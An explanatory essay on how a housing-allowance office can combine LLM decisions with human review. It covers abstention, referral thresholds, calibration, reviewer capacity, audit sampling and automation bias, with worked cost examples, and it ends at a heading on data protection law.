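By this estimate, Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, about as often as Opus 5.5 or slightly more. But it has fewer such questions than Opus 5.5, so a smaller share of its answers is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon makes the fewest errors but would leave about half of the questions for someone else to answer. If reviewers' time is scarce, it could be a worse choice than its low error count suggests.

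A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the original test, suggests that models with modest knowledge that seldom guess may be useful for routing questions to other tools, and the same reasoning could apply to routing cases to people. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so an office should test a model at the setting it will use.

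These figures measure what happens when a model lacks the knowledge, which is a different problem from a missing page. A model that guesses at obscure facts might still correctly report that a date is illegible. An office can easily test this by removing the page with the end date from files with a valid agreement and counting how often the model still answers "yes".

### Can training teach a model to abstain?

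Models guess partly because of how developers score them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that most evaluations reward a model only for producing an answer. A model that answers "I don't know" therefore gives up the chance of earning a point by guessing.

*Honesty over Accuracy* changes the reward during training. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ (lambda), and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

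p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1, it pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and with a penalty of 4 the probability has to exceed 80%. This is the same arithmetic that sets the threshold for accepting a match when the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm.

The incentive works only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and that ability may not carry over to new material. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models remained poor at abstaining on many kinds of unanswerable questions. The skill was hard to transfer to other subject areas through training, and further fine-tuning could weaken it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models built to reason step by step also fail on unanswerable questions.

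AbstentionBench counts an answer as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, even if the model never writes "I don't know". That is reasonable for a conversation, but office software that extracts only the "yes" from "probably yes, though the date is unclear" would lose the warning. An office therefore has to count how often the model chooses "unknown" from the office's own list of answers.

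Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate program that decides whether to use its answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses two sets of trivia-style questions to compare this approach with reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself through rewards. The paper distinguishes progress in selecting answers from evidence that a model abstains reliably across datasets. The method in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* also works after training, and offers statistical guarantees about how often the model answers and how often those answers are correct. Such guarantees usually depend on new cases resembling those used for calibration. A change in the benefit rules or a new type of tenancy could break that assumption without making the model answer "unknown" more often.

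The evidence supports having a person review a case when the model answers "unknown", but not relying on that trigger alone. If a model guesses half the time, the absence of an "unknown" is only weak evidence that its answer is reliable.

### An unknown is not a "no"

Suppose a third applicant sends the housing-allowance office a tenancy agreement, but the scanner cuts off the end date. The office has added "unknown" to the allowed answers, and models A and B both choose it. Because their answers match, the office's original rule does not trigger human review.

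The outcome depends on a line of code that probably nobody thought about. If the software passes a file when the answer is "yes" and closes it otherwise, an applicant whose result is "unknown" receives the same letter as someone who sent no agreement at all. The office has refused the application because it couldn't tell, but the letter gives a reason no one has established, since neither model found that the agreement was missing or out of date. People with poor scans or unusual housing would receive such letters most often.

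The application can also get lost if "unknown" is stored as NULL. In SQL, the usual database query language, a search for answers equal to "yes" leaves out NULL, and so does a search for answers not equal to "yes". If the office builds its two work lists from these searches, the application will be on neither, and the applicant will hear nothing.

Two models that can each answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" can produce nine combinations. Under the office's rule, a file should continue automatically only if both models answer "yes" or both answer "no". The other seven combinations need review by a person or a question to the applicant, and so does any file whose output is still malformed after a rerun. The software should mark these files as undecided and keep them in a queue that someone checks.

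The office should ask the third applicant specifically for the page that shows when the tenancy ends. A letter asking for "a current tenancy agreement" would probably bring back the same incomplete scan. If the applicant doesn't reply, the office's rules may allow a refusal, but a caseworker should first check that the letter asked for the right page and that the page wasn't already in the file.

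## How many cases should go to a person?

Rules based on disagreement or "unknown" answers don't limit the number of referrals, but an office has a limited number of reviewers. The office can control the number of referrals by estimating the chance that each automated answer is wrong and referring the cases above a chosen threshold. The estimate might come from the model's stated confidence, whether a second model agrees, or past error rates on similar files.

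### What a threshold trades

Moving the threshold changes coverage (the share of cases handled without referral) and the error rate among those cases. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) calls this error rate the "risk". Errors in referred cases don't count towards it.

Suppose the housing-allowance office has 1,000 files. The chance that the automated answer is wrong is 1% for each of 600 files, 5% for each of another 200, 12% for 100, 25% for 60 and 45% for the last 40. Each review costs £6 in staff time, and each wrong decision costs £60.

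| Files referred | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted files | Total cost if reviewers never err | Total cost if reviewers err in 5% of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 61 | 6.1% | £3,660 | £3,660 |
| Chance of error 45% | 96% | 43 | 4.5% | £2,820 | £2,940 |
| 25% or more | 90% | 28 | 3.1% | £2,280 | £2,580 |
| 12% or more | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | £2,160 | £2,760 |
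| 5% or more | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | £2,760 | £3,960 |
| All | 0% | 0 | – | £6,000 | £9,000 |

The first 40 reviews remove 18 wrong answers. Going from 80% to 60% coverage takes another 200 reviews and removes only 10.

### Chow's rule

If the chance of error in a file is p, accepting the answer costs £60 × p on average. Referring the file costs £6 if the reviewer is always right. Referral is therefore cheaper when p is above 10%, so the office should set its threshold there.

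If reviewers themselves err in 5% of files, a referral costs £6 plus 5% of £60, or £9. The threshold rises to 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. In general, the office should refer a file when

p > (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error) + reviewer's error rate

This is why the files in the table that have a 12% chance of error are worth referring to perfect reviewers but not to real ones.

The version with perfect reviewers is Chow's rule, from 1970. As stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), the system refers a case when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Here c is 0.1, so for a yes-or-no question the office refers every file whose probability of "yes" is from 10% to 90%, a middle zone much like Fellegi and Sunter's.

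The two possible errors rarely cost the same. If the office puts the cost of wrongly closing an application at £300, it should refer a "no" to a perfect reviewer whenever the chance of error is above 2%. An office that counts only its own costs will set this threshold too high, because it leaves out the applicant's losses, such as unpaid rent.

### Where the chance of error comes from

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are right. If a model assigns 95% confidence to its answers on a type of file but gets only 80% of them right, the office will accept answers with a 20% chance of error, believing the chance is 5%.

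*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 LLMs, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34%, but it was about 10%. A rule that uses stated confidence to decide which cases go to a person would therefore refer too few hard cases and too many easy ones.

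Newer models still have this problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but all eight models were overconfident on questions with images, and even Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by ten percentage points. Calibration also varies by task. According to *BAS* (2026), large models are almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions and severely overconfident elsewhere, so an office can't rely on a calibration figure from someone else's test.

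An office can have people check a few hundred answers at each level of stated confidence, then use the error rates they find instead of the model's numbers. However, there may be few levels to choose from. Across 25 combinations of model and test, Sun and colleagues found a median of only six levels at which to set a threshold, and typically 58% of cases shared one level. An office that wants to refer 10% of its files may find that one threshold refers 4% and the next refers 40%. Asking for confidence to three decimal places made the ranking of cases worse in all six trials. Combining ten queries per case typically gave 228 levels, but took ten times as many model calls. The office could also refer a random selection of the cases that share a level, which needs no extra model calls but leaves it to chance which of them get a human reviewer.

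### More review can mean more errors

Even if reviews were free, under the formula the office would refer a case only when the model was more likely to be wrong than the reviewer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with 1,501 online participants, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could see GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated against known answers.

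People beat the model only when its probability of "true" was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy the model. The researchers predicted that referring only the uncertain statements to people would give 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the model alone and 73.5% for people deciding everything with the model's help. A second experiment tested five policies, and the results were all within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

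The participants were members of the public who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, so a trained caseworker with the file open should be worth consulting more often. But the model was also old. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best policy would refer far fewer statements, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

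### Learning to defer

Reviewers are better at some files than others, which a single error rate doesn't show. Suppose the model is wrong on 25% of files with extension letters and reviewers are wrong on 4%. On files with illegible scans, the model is wrong on 30% and reviewers on 27%. A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer the illegible scans first. But a £6 review saves only £1.80 on an illegible scan (3% of £60), compared with £12.60 on an extension letter (21% of £60).

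Learning to defer is a family of methods that train the referral rule to account for the strengths of both the model and the reviewer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out an early form in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Some methods train the model and the rule together, while others train only the rule, which is the realistic choice for an office that rents an LLM.

The training data should contain the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the right answer for each past case, but offices seldom have the right answer. If an office uses the reviewer's answer in its place, reviewers will seem never to make mistakes, and the rule will refer too many cases to them.

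Most of these methods also assume one model and one person and learn from a fixed set of old cases, according to the review of earlier work in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). But staff join and leave, and they get tired. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with the number of cases already handled and sets upper and lower limits on the workload.

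### Sending part of a case

A person may not need to assess the whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts of a case to send to a person, a choice they call dispatching. They used peer review, where academics score papers submitted to a conference. An LLM scores every paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A person assesses only a few of these aspects, and a statistical model combines both sets of assessments to predict the average score given by the paper's reviewers.

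In the simplest version, which assumes linear relationships and asks about the same aspects for every paper, the value of asking a person about one aspect is roughly

(effect on the final score)² × (variation in human judgments that the LLM's scores can't explain)

The size of the gap between the LLM's scores and people's scores doesn't matter by itself. If the LLM always scores clarity too high by the same amount, the statistical model can subtract that amount, and a person's opinion adds nothing.

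The data covered three inexpensive LLMs and 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. GPT-5-mini performed very poorly on its own, recommending acceptance for 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Predictions based on its scores for ten aspects of each paper differed from the reviewers' average rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, by about 0.70 points. Using human assessments of all ten aspects reduced this error to 0.481, and combining the LLM's scores with only three human assessments gave a similar error of 0.475. The other two LLMs came within 0.013 points of the error with all ten human assessments.

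The rule chose the same three aspects every time: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance, so a fixed list would have worked just as well. Choosing the aspects on which the LLM and people would probably disagree most was clearly worse, by 0.08 to 0.14 points when a person assessed two aspects. This is a warning for offices that use disagreement as a trigger, although that method used predicted disagreement between a model and people, not observed disagreement between two models.

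An LLM extracted the "human" assessments from published reviews, so no reviewer took part. The people who wrote those reviews had also given the scores that the system was predicting. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's assessments to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave roughly nine-tenths of the improvement available from all ten. They don't claim that dispatching saves time, because a reviewer has to read the paper anyway.

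The rule also never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which matters a person should always assess. For a benefits office, these might include rare but serious signs, such as a mention of domestic abuse.

### When referrals outrun reviewers

Under Chow's rule, a review costs £6 no matter how many files are already waiting. Suppose the threshold sends 60 files a day to a team that can handle 50. The backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. If reviewers take the oldest file first, a newly referred file waits four working days. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog is 2,500 files and the wait is 50 working days. Capacity equal to the average number of referrals isn't enough either, because reviewers can't save the spare hours of a quiet day for a busy one.

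The office can hire reviewers or raise the threshold for review. If it raises the threshold until only 40 files a day reach reviewers, the backlog clears in another 20 working days. But in that time, 400 files that a person would have seen go through without review. If each has a 15% chance of being wrong, about 60 applicants get a wrong decision.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold that rises as the backlog grows. The rule counts the waiting that each review will cause, including delays to later cases, as part of that review's cost. If one more referral causes £3 worth of waiting, the 10% threshold rises to 15%, and when the queue is full the system accepts every LLM decision without review. In simulations with medical exam questions, this rule helped only when reviewers couldn't keep up. The simulations assumed that reviewers were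 always right.

A review threshold that changes with workload is hard to defend in a benefits office, because two applicants with identical files could be treated differently if one applied in a busy week. It seems fairer to keep the threshold fixed and reassign staff as the workload changes, at least for decisions that could leave someone unable to pay rent.

*The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, an opinion piece by do Nascimento, argues that the queue may fill with people who have variable incomes, mixed documents or unusual addresses, and who already find government hardest to deal with. The piece has no waiting-time data to support this, but it is plausible, since a model is likely to be least sure about unusual files. An average waiting time can hide long waits, so do Nascimento wants agencies to publish the 90th percentile and the age of the oldest case as well. Agencies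 should also set a maximum age for cases in the queue, and add staff, change the threshold or pause the automation when a case reaches it.

A limit on waiting time does harm if the automated answer takes effect when time runs out, because the least certain cases are then decided without review. Do Nascimento proposes the opposite default, in which adverse consequences normally pause until a person has reviewed the case. That protects someone who already receives the allowance, since their payments continue. A new applicant has no payments to continue and still owes rent, so the office would need to make provisional payments and accept that it may not recover all of them.

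### Checking the cases nobody sees

Reviewers learn about the model's errors only from the files that reach them. If the model is wrong with high confidence about a whole class of tenancies, those files are auto-accepted and nobody notices the errors. The algorithm from Saketos and colleagues gets no feedback on accepted cases either, so it starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and refers fewer cases as the evidence improves. Sending a random sample of auto-accepted files to a person is simpler, and it keeps working if the model or the applicants change.

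If the true error rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen files contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. So if reviewers check 300 files and find no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is 3 ÷ n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

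A rate just below 1% could still mean almost 200 wrong decisions among 20,000 auto-accepted files. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the office would need a sample of 3,000 files without an error. A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the checkers miss half of all errors, finding none in the 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2%. The number of files in the sample matters much more than their share of the total, so the Department for Business and Trade's sample of about 400 documents in 30,000 is more informative than it sounds.

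Simple random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate but finds few errors. Risk-weighted sampling finds more by checking a larger share of the doubtful files. Suppose 9,000 auto-accepted files have an error rate of 1%, and another 1,000 have a rate of 8%. A random sample of 300 would contain about five errors. Checking 150 files from each group would find about 13 or 14, which gives the office more to learn from. But that is about 4.5% of the sample, well above the true overall rate of 1.7%. To estimate the overall rate correctly, the office has to weight each group's rate by its share of the files: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%.

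Even with the right weights, dividing human checks equally among confidence bands can make the estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, with 200 human checks in each. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they divided the checks equally, and by 2.5 when they divided them in proportion to the size of each band. Equal division did worse because it put many checks in bands with few answers. They also found that a second model could seldom replace the human checks, because people first have to measure how often that model misjudges answers. Using a second model would have taken fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings on these questions.

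Overall figures can also hide errors that affect a small group. If 2% of applicants live on boats, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six decisions are correct, that is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in this group. For the same assurance as before, the office would need 300 files from boat dwellers alone, or every such file if there are fewer. Tan and colleagues recommend checking both errors and who receives human attention by subgroup.

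All these checks use the same reviewers. If a team that can do 50 reviews a day reserves five for random checks, it will finish its 300 files in 12 weeks. That leaves 45 reviews a day for referred files, so the office must set its threshold to refer fewer than 45 a day on average.

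## Do reviewers correct the model's mistakes?

A reviewer who receives a referred case still has to notice any error and enter the right answer. Reviewers may also change answers that were already right, so review reduces errors only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

When the two models in the housing-allowance office disagree, the better one is still right in about three of every four files. Reviewers who correct 60% of its errors in these files improve on it only if they change fewer than 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. Otherwise, the office would do better to accept the better model's answer every time.

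### Following advice, and following it selectively

Reviewers may go along with automated output (automation bias) and so accept too many wrong answers. They may instead follow advice only when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence), in which case they may also reject right answers.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came either from an algorithm or from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. (People could still have trusted both too much, which this comparison would not reveal.)

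The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it didn't find this selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to bias because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits.

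In an experiment described in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers selectively followed advice from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. This gives officers a chance to correct a faulty system, but it also means that a fair system would do little to reduce an officer's bias.

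Selective adherence is a particular problem when cases are referred because two models disagree, since one of the two answers will always match the reviewer's first impression. If she distrusts an applicant, she can cite the model that answered "no". An office can guard against this by having her record which page of the file settled the question instead of which model she agreed with.

Whether a study finds automation bias depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not, although its list of nine includes one study twice. Five of the nine used crowdworkers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing work that suited their jobs, and the few that did find it among experts on realistic tasks reported much weaker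 effects. Experiments with crowdworkers therefore probably overstate the problem for trained caseworkers, though caseworkers with long queues also have reason to hurry.

### How 2,784 people checked an AI's figures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) illustrates automation bias with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people. It reports that participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort or when they held more favourable views of AI. The original study contains both findings, but also results that make them less alarming.

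Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed online participants ten tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a figure labelled as the AI's, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had produced the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that LLMs had made in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, of which four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one.

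Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, and the others also had to enter the right figure. The extra step made people miss more errors but also reject fewer correct suggestions. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. An office could avoid favouring either answer by making both take the same effort, for example by asking for a page number with every "yes" and a short reason with every "no".

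A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong didn't affect later performance either.

People with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. The test also favoured distrustful people, because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. The better model is usually right on the office's referred files, so a reviewer who habitually distrusts it could easily make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

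Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of simple slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them meant applying a rule from the instructions. With so few tables, these rates partly reflect the particular examples, but the gap is large. A reviewer may reliably notice that a model has misread a date but struggle to decide whether a landlord's letter extends a tenancy.

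### When the reviewer knows less than the model

People find it harder to correct a model in a field they don't know. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, here that the model is probably right.

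In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer, discussed the question with an OpenAI model from 2023, and could then revise. The model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the discussion to 71% after it. They would have reached 75% by copying the model every time.

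According to the published figures, participants spoiled more of the model's answers than they corrected. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong (38%), though in 20 of those 72 the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. They were wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right (about 18%).

More time and better pay did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and the same happened in a later group offered a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more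 confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

Ten other people researched the same questions without an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others did very badly. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them to this group at random. But scores varied much more without AI, which suggests that seeing the same answer leads reviewers to make the same mistakes. If so, a second reviewer who has also seen the answer adds less protection than the office might expect.

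These participants were amateurs judging specialist questions, whereas a caseworker should know more about tenancies than the model does. That difference seems to matter a lot. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together tended to do better than either alone only when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding people usually made the results worse.

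### What a caseworker knows that the model misses

In child welfare, staff often do know more than a model. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. They gave about 6,000 casenotes on 100 families to Llama 3.1, a small model that could run on their own computers. The model summarised each note, then decided whether the summary showed progress on an activity in the family's service plan. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about ambiguous ones.

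Agreement (kappa) was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for those lasting 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest. The main problem was false positives. The model marked 27% of the irrelevant notes as relevant in the shortest cases and 47% in cases of 233 to 387 days. It was therefore least reliable on the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand.

The model made some mistakes because it lacked professional knowledge. A "safety plan" has a specific meaning in child welfare, but the model counted almost any remark about safety as one. It also failed to recognise that a hospital's initials and a reference to "Form 1" meant that a mother was receiving mental-health care. Other mistakes occurred because the researchers had removed names from the data for privacy. The model then couldn't tell which parent had done something, while the human reader could often work it out from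 context.

A newer model would probably avoid many of these errors, but it could not settle every ambiguous case. One plan called for the agency to help separated parents work with a family mediator. The parents were in conflict, so the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits herself, in effect acting as the mediator. The agency's managers might say that this was outside her job and did not count as progress, but frontline staff often do this to build trust with a family. A reviewer who changes the model's answer here isn't necessarily correcting a mistake, because the agency has not decided on the right answer.

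The study compared a model with human labels and did not test whether reviewers would catch the model's errors. It does suggest that they would need to see more than the model's summary to do so. A reviewer who saw only the summary would not have seen the initials and form number she needed to recognize that it was incomplete.

### What should the reviewer see?

An office can show the reviewer only the file, or add one model's answer, both models' answers, or the models' reasons as well. If she sees only the file, she can't anchor on a model's answer. The Department for Transport noted this risk when people started from its tool's labels.

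Hiding a model's answer can also influence reviewers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged three patient cases without AI and six with it. Some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while the system withheld some predictions from others. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). Perhaps they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A benefits office that hides the models' answers should tell reviewers that a blank field is not evidence for either answer.

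When a case is referred to a reviewer because models disagreed, showing only the better model's answer is probably the worst choice. The reviewer sees a plausible answer from a system that is usually right, and doesn't learn that another model gave a different answer.

Showing reviewers both sides has some experimental support. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers before they questioned it. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. But they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, which is the most encouraging result so far for an office that relies on reviewers to catch errors. The researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs repeating, although they cite a similar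 pattern in a study that used weak LLMs in place of human judges.

The evidence for showing a model's reasons for its own answer is weaker. *‘Just like I thought’* found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to help them check GPT-4's answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and in the first group of 67 people, those who had it did slightly worse. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

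Better-written reasons could even make reviewers less accurate. Recchia and colleagues cite a study in which models argued for assigned answers, half of which were wrong. People agreed more often with stronger models and were less accurate as a result. A reference to page 11 of the file is safer than a persuasive paragraph because the reviewer can check it in a few seconds.

Explanations may still be useful for other purposes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, concerns the fairness of people's decisions as well as their accuracy. It measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch mistakes because agreeing with a correct recommendation is not a bias.

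### A blind first reviewer

One reviewer can judge a case without the model's influence while a second uses the model's output. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a procedure at Meta, which checks conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents.

1. An LLM judge and a first reviewer label the same conversation independently, for example on whether the agent completed the customer's task.
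2. If the labels match, the shared label becomes final.
3. If they differ, the conversation goes to a second, more reliable reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the decision.
4. Senior staff check a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

For one agent, the judge alone was right about task completion 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and the combined procedure 82.1%. For another, the judge alone and people alone were each right 75.0% of the time, and the combined procedure 81.7%. The results are promising, but Luo and Gao report no confidence intervals. The combined procedure also added a stronger reviewer for the difficult conversations, which might have improved accuracy just as much if the first reviewer had not been blind.

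The procedure cannot reveal a mistake that the first reviewer and the judge share, just as comparing two models cannot reveal a mistake that both make. Only the senior staff could find it, and only if their checks include conversations on which the labels matched.

Asking a single reviewer to decide before she sees the model's answer is cheaper, but there is little evidence that it helps. Everyone in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues answered before consulting the model. The average probability they assigned to the model's answer still rose from 53% to 81% after they saw it. No group skipped the first step, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped. The participants also had little basis for their first answers, while a caseworker would have the file.

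Meta's version is stronger because the first reviewer cannot revise her label after seeing the judge's. An office with only one reviewer per file could at least save her first answer and require a reason for any change. It could then count how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Blind review may also help staff keep their skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. Caseworkers who always see a suggested answer could lose skill in the same way, although nobody has shown this for benefits work.

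### Do planted errors keep reviewers alert?

An office can mix files with known answers into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. Meta does this to measure its reviewers' accuracy. According to Luo and Gao, regular testing against known answers led the company to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. When accuracy fell too low, managers also investigated the cause. After one investigation, the share of failed conversations the process detected rose from 58% to 80%. There was no comparison group, so the increase may have had other causes.

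This supports using planted files for measurement, but doesn't establish that they train people to notice errors. Bengio and colleagues list "reliance drills", which test whether staff rely too much on AI, among proposed remedies for automation bias. They also cite research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. But in Beck and colleagues' study, three wrong suggestions in a row did not make people more careful afterwards. The participants received no feedback on those three, though, so an exercise in which a supervisor goes through the missed errors could work better.

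The planted files should include right answers as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. With 100 files of each kind, an office could estimate a correction rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. It should keep these files separate from live claims, so that a reviewer's mistake doesn't affect an applicant.

Meta's experience also shows why an office should measure the model separately from the reviewers. When the company first compared its LLM judge with careful human audits, after over a year of use, the judge was no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the agent's own limitations. Luo and Gao conclude that the human reviewers had been making up for the judge's weakness.

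### The final count in the housing-allowance office

In the example with a correlation of 0.3, reviewers received 1,008 files because the models disagreed. The better model was wrong on 254 of these, about half of its 500 errors, and right on the other 754.

Suppose reviewers correct 80% of the 254 errors and spoil 5% of the 754 right answers. They correct about 203 and spoil about 38, so the total falls from 500 to about 335. Other reviewers would produce very different totals:

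| What reviewers do | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 254 | 0 | 246 |
| Correct 80%, spoil 5% | 203 | 38 | 335 |
| Correct 50%, spoil 5% | 127 | 38 | 411 |
| Always accept the better model's answer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Correct 38%, spoil 18% | 95 | 135 | 540 |

The last row uses the rates from the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Its participants saw almost the same mix of right and wrong answers as the office's reviewers, from a model that was right three times out of four. If caseworkers did no better than those amateurs, the office would have more errors after review than before.

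If each review costs £6 and each wrong decision costs £60, the 1,008 reviews cost £6,048. Reviewers who correct 80% of the errors remove a net 165 errors, which saves £9,900. Reviewers who correct only 50% remove a net 89, which saves £5,340, so the office loses money even though its decisions improve.

A second reviewer would help a little. If she checked the 241 files on which the first reviewer overruled the better model, and was right on 90% of them, she would restore most of the 38 correct answers that the first reviewer had made wrong, but she would also undo about 20 good corrections. The total number of errors would fall from 335 to about 321. She would not see the 51 errors that the first reviewer had left in place.

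Of the 335 remaining errors, 246 were on files that never reached a reviewer because both models had made the same mistake. Raising the reviewers' correction rate from 80% to 90% would remove about 25 errors. Choosing a pair of models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.3 would remove about 49 with the correction rate still at 80%, but reviewers would have 130 more files to read.

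## When does the law count human involvement as meaningful?

The legal tests for human involvement concern what a reviewer knew, what she could change and whether she considered the case. They don't measure how often she was right, so a careful caseworker can pass even if she changes some correct answers to wrong ones, and one who approves each answer in a few seconds may fail even if all the answers are correct.

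Most of these tests come from data protection law, which has special rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU forbids many such decisions, while the UK now allows most of them with safeguards. A decision that fails the test is therefore not always unlawful, but failing does change the office's duties to the applicant.

### Article 22 and the German credit score

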